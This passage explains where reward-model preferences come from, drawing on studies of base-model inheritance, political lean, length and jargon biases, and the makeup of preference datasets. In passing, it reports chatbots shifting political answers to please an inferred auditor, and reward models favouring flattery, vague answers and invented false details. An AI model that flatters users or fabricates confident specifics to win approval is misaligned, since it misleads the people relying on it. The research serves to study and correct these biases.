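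If the reward models inherited these leanings, the base models should already have them. Base models don't produce rewards, so Christian and colleagues used the probabilities they assign to possible next words. They put the same 54 questions to small versions of Gemma and Llama and ranked 82 nouns by their probability as the answer. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, and the pattern reversed for negative questions. This held for both the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions and the original versions, which had only learned to predict text.

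The researchers then compared the two models over their whole shared vocabulary. In theory, reinforcement learning raises a word's probability according to its reward, so the change in the word's log probability gives the reward, apart from a scale and a constant. The same calculation works when neither model was trained from the other, and here it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

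Taken literally, the calculation gives absurd results for words that neither model would ever say, because the ratio of two minute probabilities can be enormous. The researchers therefore weighted each word by its average probability in the two models. If $p$ is the word's probability in Gemma and $q$ its probability in Llama, the score is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,\big(\log q - \log p\big)$$

As a made-up example, suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20% of the time. The score for "Love" is then 0.4 × (−1.10), or −0.44. A meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger log ratio, 6.9, but its weighted score is almost zero.

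To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they used the measure to compare the copy with the original, all ten words were at the top of the list of differences.

For the step from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens in the vocabulary, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally widened as the models grew. This is strong evidence that the contrast existed before any reward modelling, and it makes model size an unlikely explanation.

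### Does preference training remove the difference?

The most direct test is to train different base models on the same labels. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search on each copy.

When the two models were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies as the models moved towards each other, then stabilised without closing. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

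The researchers also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring them close together. The choice of dataset made little difference. However, a third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. During training on the Skywork data, that gap seemed, if anything, to widen.

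Two other reward models, which an outside developer built on Gemma and Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The developer had added a term to the training objective, called a regulariser, to preserve each base model's ability to generate text. This term may also have preserved the base models' leanings, but nobody has trained the same two models without it.

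These figures are a poor basis for a general rule about how much data is enough. The team reports one finished model for each condition, so we can't tell how much the gap would vary between runs. The training curves come from a single question. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Retraining the whole network might overwrite more of what the model started with.

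Both models were trained on the same 77,000 labels. Even so, a researcher probing the Gemma-based model would have concluded that the raters cared more about relationships than a researcher probing the Llama-based model would have, so at least one of them would have been wrong about the raters.

### A political lean from factual labels

A reward model can lean to one side on a subject that its labels barely cover. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. They scored the statements with three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

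This left lean could have reflected the raters' politics, so the researchers trained new reward models on labels that recorded only whether a statement was true. They trained three sizes of the base model Pythia on each of four sets of true and false statements, which covered everyday knowledge, school science, encyclopedia entries and common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements again scored higher on average, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models.

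The researchers tested two explanations for the left lean. The first was that the factual datasets might have contained political material. The researchers found such material in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training. The second was that true statements and left-leaning ones might share superficial features, such as fewer negations. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases. It reproduced the lean for one dataset, the everyday facts that language models had written, but showed no clear relationship to the results for the other three.

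The lean also varied by topic. In the truth-trained models, it was strongest on labour unions, where left-leaning statements scored 0.23 higher after adjustment for differences between models. Right-leaning statements scored 0.15 higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxes. A single left-to-right preference wouldn't produce this pattern.

Fulay and colleagues left the source of the lean open, though no rater's political choices were involved. Pythia may have already favoured the left-leaning statements, and training on the factual labels may not have changed that. Alternatively, the labels may have trained the model to reward statements that resemble established facts, and Pythia may have learned from its training text to associate some left-leaning positions with such facts. Training the same models to prefer the false statements would help distinguish these explanations, since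 the lean should persist if it was inherited but not if it came from learning to prefer true statements.

Later research supports an early origin but doesn't prove it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared versions of the language model OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. From the base model onwards, the versions took the same side on policy issues, mostly the left, and differed only in how strongly. By contrast, Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that base models tend to lean right and move left when developers fine-tune them, a finding that prompted Fulay's study.

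In the same research, the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia was the only model that slightly favoured restrictive migration policy, whereas Fulay's truth-trained Pythia models scored left-leaning statements on immigration higher. If the smaller versions Fulay used resemble the larger one, inheritance from the base model can't by itself explain those scores. But base models follow questions poorly, so their measured positions are weak evidence.

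Elle found a different kind of lean in seven reward models, including two of the public ones in Fulay's study, by having them score answers to questions from American opinion surveys. Their scores best matched the opinions of less formally educated people from the South, and matched those of people with more extreme political views relatively poorly. Ordering the groups by how well they matched gave similar results for each model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, although the models had different base models and training data.

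This similarity could come from a shared source, such as the web text that most base models learn from. It could also come from the method, which turns a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages. A model that barely distinguishes between the answers will produce nearly equal percentages, so it will look most like whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, whatever that group believes.

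Chatbots are a less reliable guide because their political answers depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six chatbots leaned left on three questionnaires, but their answers moved to the right when the user appeared to be a conservative Republican. The models that had leaned furthest left moved the most.

### Why did training data dominate in the prefix study?

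These findings seem to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' study of phrases such as "I am a woman", in which reward models built on seven different base models converged on the same preferences after training on Reddit votes. The study used only about 10,000 pairs from each forum, a tenth of what it took to bring Llama and Gemma close to each other on agency and communion.

The two studies conflict less when we compare what they measured. Kumar and colleagues found that the models favoured the same phrase, but the strength of the effect depended on the base model. On the legal advice forum, statements of gender changed accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points in the reward model built on Llama 2 7B and by 14 points in the one built on GPT-J-6B. If we compare only direction, the Gemma- and Llama-based models in the other study also show the same pattern, since communion words outnumber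 agency words at the top of both rankings.

The rest may depend on how often the feature comes up in the training data. Thousands of Reddit votes may have involved personal statements, but few ordinary preference pairs require a rater to choose between freedom and love.

A simple formula illustrates why this matters. Suppose the base model starts with a lean of $b$ on some feature, the labels express a lean of $d$, and $n$ of the training pairs bear on the feature. If the starting lean carries as much weight as $k$ such pairs, the trained model's lean is

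$$w = \frac{n\,d + k\,b}{n + k}$$

and two base models trained on the same data keep a fraction $k/(n+k)$ of their original gap. Let $k$ be 500. With 10,000 pairs, of which 30% bear on the feature, the models keep 14% of the gap. If only 1% of the pairs bear on it, they keep 83%, and even 100,000 such pairs leave 33%.

These numbers are invented, and a neural network doesn't literally calculate this average. For example, the formula can't explain why Qwen's gap seemed to widen. Neither study counted how many of its training pairs were relevant to the feature it tested, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

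Results on response length suggest that developers can push a reward model's preference past neutral when the training data contain plenty of evidence about a feature. Almost every pair of responses differs in length, so the data contain plenty of evidence about it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with short and long correct solutions. An older model scored the long solutions higher. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, scored them lower.

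### From single words to whole answers

Raters rarely compare one-word answers. Christian and colleagues extended their search to longer ones with an algorithm that starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The highest-scoring answers it found still praised love or stressed that the question was subjective, but many were ungrammatical and full of emojis. They ran the two- and three-token searches on only one model, based on Gemma, so the results can't show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama persists in longer answers.

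*RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to the test set used in the dialect audit, provides evidence from ordinary responses. It trained 120 reward models with various combinations of base model and preference data, then had them rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect held when the reward models were separated by training data. Training data also mattered, since reward models trained on preference pairs that included responses from Tulu, a family of models derived from Llama, favoured Tulu's responses more.

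In the same experiment, the relative influence of the base model and the data varies with the subject. For each combination, the table gives the best reward model's accuracy at picking factually correct answers and at judging whether a response handled a risky request properly.

| Base model | Facts, Tulu data | Facts, Skywork data | Safety, Tulu data | Safety, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
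| Tulu 8B | 74.3% | 62.9% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 69.1% | 60.6% | 78.4% | 83.6% |
| Llama 8B | 75.4% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 92.0% |

For facts, switching the dataset changed accuracy by 9 to 13 points, while switching the base model changed it by at most 6. For safety, the dataset changed accuracy by 5 to 7 points and the base model by up to 8. These results measure accuracy rather than values, and GPT-4o rather than people labelled the Tulu data. But they come from full-length responses, and they show that neither the base model nor the data always has the larger effect.

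Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar mixture in chatbots. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets, then asked the models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and Qwen continued to put more weight on being informative than Llama did, whichever dataset it was trained on.

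Models trained on Anthropic's human judgments nevertheless gave more weight to kindness than models trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from AI. The final weights differed between Qwen and Llama, but switching datasets shifted them in the same direction. That shared shift is therefore better evidence about the labels than either model's final weights.

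## Where do reward models and people disagree about the same responses?

People may not share a preference that appears in a reward model's scores, whether it came from the labels or the base model. The most direct check is to compare people's judgments with reward models' scores on the same responses, as Mannering and colleagues did with photographs of faces. Several teams have since made similar comparisons with text, though some used a language model in place of human judges.

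### Five features, judged by people and by models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features common in chatbots' answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o used Reber and colleagues' double rewrite to produce two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature and one with less.

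Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, scored both versions. Three people also compared each pair, and the majority choice was used. For four of the features, these people were US and UK workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The questions about vagueness required expertise in language research, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, knowing what the study was testing.

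Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most judges prefer that version. The study reports two measures over $N$ pairs:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model chooses the feature, and the average of $h_i$ is the corresponding rate for people. Miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the majority of judges.

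| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 50% |
| Flattery | slightly less than people | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |

The reward models and people therefore both favored structure, but only the models favored long and vague answers. Jargon had little effect on the models' scores, while people clearly disliked it.

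The models and the judges chose flattering answers at similar rates, but they often chose different ones. On jargon, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Two parties choosing the jargon version independently, at rates of 47.5% and 20.9%, would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The models and judges disagreed on over 50%.

Reward models and people disagree partly because the human judges disagree with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among three judges by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. The average was 72% for length and 74% for flattery. Judges choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or slightly less if they could also declare a tie, as these judges could. No reward model could reliably predict such verdicts. The judges agreed more on structure (81%) and vagueness (86%).

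### How a weak correlation becomes a rule

The researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to look for the source of the models' preferences. When only one answer was structured, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled as preferred 54.4% of the time, although the Prolific judges chose the answer with jargon in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs.

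Both figures could be right, even for the same people. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so an answer with jargon may win because it is also more accurate. In an invented dataset, suppose one answer in every pair contains jargon and one is more accurate, and these are the same answer in 70% of pairs. Raters who are indifferent to jargon choose the more accurate answer 82% of the time. A reward model that can detect jargon but not accuracy would learn the following from three different rater pools:

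| Raters choose jargon when accuracy is equal | Labels that favour jargon | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | +0.77 |
| 50% | 63% | +0.52 |
| 40% | 56% | +0.26 |

The model shows a stronger preference than the first pool has, a preference where the second pool has none, and the opposite of the third pool's preference. A real reward model can partly detect accuracy, so its errors would be smaller.

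Skew is a win rate, so even the smallest of these gaps is enough for the version with jargon to win every matched pair, although the labels favoured jargon only 56% of the time. Best-of-N sampling would also pick the version with jargon every time if the candidate responses were otherwise equal. A skew of 89.5% for structure therefore doesn't prove that the model learned too large a gap from labels that favoured structure 65.5% of the time. A majority vote among people also magnifies a preference, but less. If three judges each chose the longer answer 39% of the time, the majority would choose it in about 34% of pairs.

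Across the five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices in the rewritten pairs and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn subtle patterns in the training data into much stronger preferences.

Their data support this explanation better for jargon than for length or vagueness. The training labels slightly favoured jargon, which could explain why the models didn't share the judges' dislike of it. But length and vagueness had about the same correlation with the labels as with the judges' choices, so a simple correlation in the labels can't explain why the models favoured these features so much more than the judges did. The models may have inherited the preference from their base models, or learned it from some other feature that often accompanies long or vague answers.

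The researchers then trained the models on 500 to 1,000 extra pairs per feature. In most of these pairs, the losing answer had been rewritten to contain the feature. The models chose answers with jargon 26 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 13 to 39), vague answers 30 points less often and long answers 15 points less often. Disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but by only 3 for length, which is well within the margin of error. The models' overall preference for length moved closer to people's, with little sign that they had learned which long answers people like. The experiment shows that new labels can weaken a preference, whatever produced it.

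### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested features that researchers already suspected. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to search for others. It defines a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's average score but that a judge tends to reject. Because human judgments are expensive, the judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

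The search covers 20 topics, such as requests for help with Python code and questions about events that never happened. For each topic, several chatbots write answers and the reward model scores them. A language model then proposes features that high-scoring answers seem to share. To test each feature, another language model adds it to existing answers while changing as little else as possible. The search keeps the features that best combine a large rise in score with a low approval rate from the judge. A language model writes variations on these, and the cycle repeats.

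The team applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They found 17 candidate biases in seven of the topics. On new prompts, ten of these had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge.

One strange candidate was triple spacing between words. A typo in one of the sampled answers had led to tests of other typographical oddities. Spelling errors lowered the average score by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but triple spaces raised it by 0.41. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that increase predicts that raters would choose the triple-spaced version about 60% of the time, but the judge chose it 3% of the time.

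The search also found that the reward model favoured unsupported quotations in answers about fictitious events. Wang and colleagues then added specific false details to such answers. The reward model's score rose by an average of 2.52, which implies that it would prefer the version with the false details 93% of the time, while the judge preferred that version only 16% of the time.

Few raters can have compared normal spacing with triple spacing, so the reward model probably extrapolated its spacing preference from something else. Invented details are more likely to have tempted raters. A rater with no time to check facts may well prefer a confident, specific answer, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLHF can make answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Claude's rejection of the false details shows that the reward model favours something undesirable,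 but raters may have favoured it too.

Language models are also imperfect substitutes for people. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A search that relies on a language model as the judge would miss any bias the judge shares with the reward model.

### Explaining individual disagreements

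In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to list behaviours, such as giving the conclusion first, that might explain why one answer in a pair scored higher. They test each explanation by having another language model add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests.

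After this training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the models involved, compared with about 25% if the edits moved scores up or down at random. Many plausible explanations of a reward model's preferences therefore fail when tested.

He and colleagues count a behaviour as a potential bias only if the reward model also disagrees with the human preference for the original pair. They applied this rule to 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, and GPT-5.5 sorted the results into six biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own context, straying into related topics, decisive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Their example of decisive wording is changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

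Requiring both conditions is stricter than looking at scores alone, but it doesn't show that people dislike the behaviour. Suppose a person prefers a correct, plain answer and the reward model prefers a wrong, polished one. If polishing raises the score, polish meets both conditions. But the person may also like polish and care more about correctness. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to judge the rewritten pairs directly.

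The edits can also change more than the intended behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a muddled answer to "Why can cattle fly?" suggests that cattle have wings. To make it answer the question directly, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The added sentence also corrects the answer.

The preferences that the reward model contradicted may also not all have been human. He and colleagues describe them as human, but the main preference dataset in their study is UltraFeedback, whose labels came from AI. For any of the 50 pairs that came from UltraFeedback, the disagreement is between the reward model and another AI.

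### When the judges are not the raters

The Prolific workers who judged Bharadwaj's pairs did not label the reward models' training data. If they reject jargon that a reward model favours, the model may be an inaccurate record of its raters' preferences, or those raters may have liked jargon more than the Prolific workers do. The Prolific workers also had to justify every choice in writing, which may have made them less tolerant of impressive but unhelpful answers.

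A comparison with outside judges can show whether the reward model reflects those judges' preferences. It can also refute the claim that people in general share a bias, but it can't show that the original raters didn't have it. When the model and the judges agree, as with the attractive faces, that only makes it plausible that the bias came from the raters.

A stronger comparison uses people from the original rater pool whose choices were left out of the model's training data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) makes this comparison with two datasets. One is PRISM, in which about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated answers written by 21 language models. The other is the English-language part of the five-country dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

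For each dataset, the team trained 25 copies of a small reward model, leaving out about a fifth of the raters each time. They then compared the average probability that the copies gave to a rater's actual choice:

$$\text{memorisation} = p(\text{choice} \mid \text{in training}) - p(\text{choice} \mid \text{left out})$$

If copies trained on a choice give it a probability of 0.9 and copies not trained on it give it 0.4, the difference is 0.5. The copies trained on the choice have memorised it, because they could not have predicted it from what they learned from other raters.

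The reward models agreed with 63% of the choices they had not seen in PRISM and 69% in the other dataset. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of their success was which language model had written each answer. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the raters did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85. But when a rater preferred an answer from a generally unpopular language model, reward models that had not trained on that choice were much less likely to predict it. The reward models had learned something true about the raters' average preferences and applied it too widely. An auditor who probed such a reward model might conclude that raters valued the popular language models' style, when they may have valued something else about those answers.

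Verhoeven and colleagues also found that, on new pairs, the reward models favoured longer and more complex answers and had to memorise the cases in which a rater had chosen a short one. Similarly, the models did well when raters preferred the answer that complied with a request, but had to memorise the cases in which raters preferred a refusal.

These results are associations. The team also trained for longer than necessary to study memorisation, and accuracy was slightly higher after one pass through the data, at 65% and 72%. A developer who stopped after one pass might see less memorisation.

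A single language model wrote all the answers in the five-country dataset, so the reward models could not use the writer's identity as a shortcut. They did markedly worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education, who made up about 14% of the raters. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to recruitment, because nearly all of these raters joined in a second wave meant to include more people with less education. They found no difference in the group's English proficiency or choice of topics. But education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that the data can hardly separate their effects. The reward models may have done worse on these raters because they valued different things in an answer and were too few to influence the scores much.

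## What do the preference datasets themselves show?

Researchers with access to the labels can study people's choices directly, without the biases a reward model inherits from its base model or the patterns it overgeneralizes. They still have to find out who or what made each label, and why the labeler preferred one answer when the two differed in many ways.

### Who made the labels?

Paid or recruited raters labelled only some of the widely used datasets. Others contain votes, or the judgments of a language model.

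| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Language models | About 115 raters |
| PRISM | 21 language models | About 1,400 raters |
| Community Alignment | One language model | 3,603 raters |
| Chatbot Arena | Many language models | Visitors to a website |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users, through upvotes |
| MultiPref | Language models | Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo |
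| UltraFeedback | Language models | A language model |
| Tulu 3 preference data | Language models | GPT-4o |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and Community Alignment is the five-country dataset. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one.

People's judgments may have helped to train the models that labelled UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 data, but those people never saw these responses.

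It may be hard to tell from preference labels alone who or what produced them. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 pairs of responses from MultiPref, each labelled by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. They had another language model mark which response showed more of each of many traits, then measured how closely these marks matched the labels. A score of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the trait applies to every pair and the response with more of it is always preferred. Length scored 0.30 to 0.32 with experts, 0.37 with non-experts and 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo. Structured formatting scored 0.22 to 0.23 with experts, 0.25 to 0.26 with non-experts and 0.29 with GPT-4 Turbo. Someone who saw only these results could easily mistake GPT-4 Turbo for another group of non-experts.

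Even when people made the labels, a dataset may not record who made each one. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that Anthropic released no information about the rater behind each HH-RLHF label, so nobody can study how the dataset's 115 raters differed. Reddit upvotes are even less like a single rater's choice, because they combine the votes of many readers who may never have compared the two comments.

### What could the raters have revealed?

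Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three steps. Someone writes a prompt $p$, someone or something produces two responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a rater supplies a label $y$:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

The responses determine a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between the responses in a pair. The labels can reveal a preference only about these features, so if every response gave secular advice, the labels couldn't reveal a preference for religious advice. Only the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which response raters chose, describe the raters' choices.

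This is a practical problem, because language models tend to give answers with similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested 21 models on everyday requests, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. When a model produced four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned traditional, and only 30% included one that leaned towards survival. Yet when 15,000 people in five countries chose among hand-picked answers, their choices varied widely on both dimensions within each country.

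The same researchers then tested whether training could recover a known preference from such answers. GPT-4o acted as the rater, choosing the most traditional answer from each set, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on its choices. With the original PRISM answers, the trained model was more traditional than the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The figure rose to 81% when the answers came from a single model asked for four answers representing "diverse values". The rater had the same preference both times, so a trained model can show a value only weakly because the answers seldom gave raters a chance to express it.

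PRISM and Community Alignment show the same effect with real raters. Both projects asked people to talk to a model about something related to their values. Movva and colleagues found that the paired responses in PRISM differ mostly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. Those in Community Alignment differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel. This is probably because PRISM's responses came from 21 models working independently, while Community Alignment's collectors used the request for diverse values.

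### Finding preferences without a list

Most studies of preference data start with a list of features to test. Movva and colleagues instead developed a three-step method that finds the features in the data.

The first step turns each of the two responses, A and B, into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active for each pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of that feature. For emoji use, a positive value means that A uses more emojis than B.

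These features are only numbers at first, so in the second step GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model uses that description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels correlate with its values.

The third step estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

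Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ is the estimate of interest. Including $\ell$ keeps a general liking for long answers from appearing as a liking for, say, detailed examples. For readability, the researchers report how much A's chance of winning changes when the feature moves from B to A. A change of −34 percentage points means that a response with the feature wins about 33% of the time against one without it and loses about 67%.

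Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming. As one check, they used a simple model to predict raters' choices from the features alone. Across five datasets, it averaged 0.672 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Reward models trained on the same datasets averaged 0.766. On average, the features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so most of what makes HH-RLHF's labels predictable is missing from its list of features.

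The researchers also used 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment's raters had written for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. This is good evidence that the features often concern things raters notice, but weaker evidence about what they like, because the comparison ignored direction. For example, a rater's praise for a discussion of AI counted as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

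The descriptions are also approximate. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed the test in the second step, and the average correlation between descriptions and features was only 0.33. The regression examines one feature at a time and adjusts only for length, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effects of other traits that tend to accompany it. The embeddings leave out the prompt, so a feature can capture that an answer discusses religion but not whether the user asked about it.

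### The same feature in different datasets

The strongest preferences differ greatly between datasets, as these examples show.

| The response... | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| refuses the user's request | Chatbot Arena | −31 |
| helps with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| won't give opinions on controversial topics | PRISM | −14 |
| asserts definite opinions | PRISM | −8 |
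| expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| gives a definite answer | Reddit | +8 |
| uses informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| uses headings, lists and bold type | Chatbot Arena | +19 |
| uses prose instead of lists | Community Alignment | −48 |

The features in this table come from separate analyses, so similar descriptions may refer to slightly different things. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal tone also helped on Chatbot Arena, but it was the most heavily penalised of the 12 features in PRISM.

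The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and rating tasks as well as their raters, so we can't conclude from them that Anthropic's raters were more serious and more cautious than the visitors to Chatbot Arena. Anthropic collected part of HH-RLHF to teach harmlessness, so its raters could have favoured refusals because the task called for it. PRISM encouraged conversations about subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to offend. The hedging that HH-RLHF's raters disliked often came from a model that expressed confusion about an ordinary question, so they might still want an honest "I don't know" when a question has no clear answer.

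The preference for formatting is more consistent. Raters favoured structured answers over plain prose across datasets, which makes it harder to attribute this preference to one group of people or one set of instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also favoured structured answers, so the preference isn't distinctively human.

### Do raters dislike sustainability?

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability have a 34-point lower win rate. The feature is active in 13% of pairs, so the result is based on more than a few examples. Taken at face value, this suggests that the raters were hostile to environmentalism.

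Movva and colleagues doubt this, partly because 75% of the raters identify as centrist or left-leaning. That figure excludes raters who didn't place themselves on the political scale. In the tables accompanying the final dataset, about 48% of all raters call themselves centrist or left-leaning, 16% right-leaning, and 36% take no position. Either way, the raters' politics are a weak guide here, because centrists may care little about the environment, and a committed environmentalist may not want to hear about it from a chatbot while planning an outfit.

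The pairs themselves are more informative. One user asked for help building a website as a beginner. The winning answer started with the site's purpose and audience, while the losing one started with the environmental impact of having an online presence. Another user wanted ideas for formal clothes, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping. A third asked what was driving the growth of remote work. The losing answer named environmental concerns, which are relevant but probably less important than work-life balance, the cause described in the winning answer. In each case, a rater who cared about the environment could still have found the winning answer more useful.

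The off-topic answers probably result from how Community Alignment's collectors generated responses. For the first prompt in each conversation, they asked Llama 3.3 for three answers that represented diverse values, plus a default answer that only had to be brief and complete. Asking for diverse values makes sense when the user's question is about raising children, but when it is about building a website, the model can comply by adding a theme the user never mentioned. The technique therefore made more values measurable but also linked those values to off-topic answers.

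Other themes also lose points, as they should if irrelevance is the cause. Answers lose 25 points for cultural or spiritual reflections, and 10 each for a focus on luxury or on relaxation and well-being. They gain 20 points for not emphasising community ties and 19 for not emphasising technology. If raters' dislike were the cause instead, they would have to dislike all these themes, which have little in common politically. The largest gain, 36 points, goes to answers that give practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or philosophical one.

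The survey of 15,000 people also suggests that people like answers that don't promote a theme. Participants chose among four answers, three written to express particular values and one that was Llama's default. Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The default answers may have had other advantages, however.

One result suggests that irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty on sustainability. When Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features from Community Alignment into a single regression, all ten still predicted the raters' choices. Given the size of its effect, sustainability must have been among them, along with the feature for direct, practical answers. So directness, as the method measures it, doesn't fully account for the penalty. But that feature is only a rough substitute for relevance, which depends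 on the prompt. A better test would compare answers to questions where sustainability matters, such as which car to buy. In one written explanation, a rater noted approvingly that a restaurant recommendation included locally sourced and sustainable food.

The regression can't show whether raters disliked sustainability or digressions, because it estimates the sum of the two effects. A 34-point drop corresponds to about −0.7 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Raters who mildly liked sustainability (+0.3) and disliked digressions (−1.0) would produce that number, and so would raters who disliked sustainability (−0.7) and didn't mind digressions.

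A reward model trained on these labels might learn to lower the score of any answer that mentions sustainability. Such models can turn a modest pattern in the labels into a much stronger rule. An auditor who tested the model with matched answers about cars could find a large, statistically solid penalty and trace it to labels that real people made, but would still not be justified in concluding that those people opposed environmentalism.

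### What happens when the labels change?

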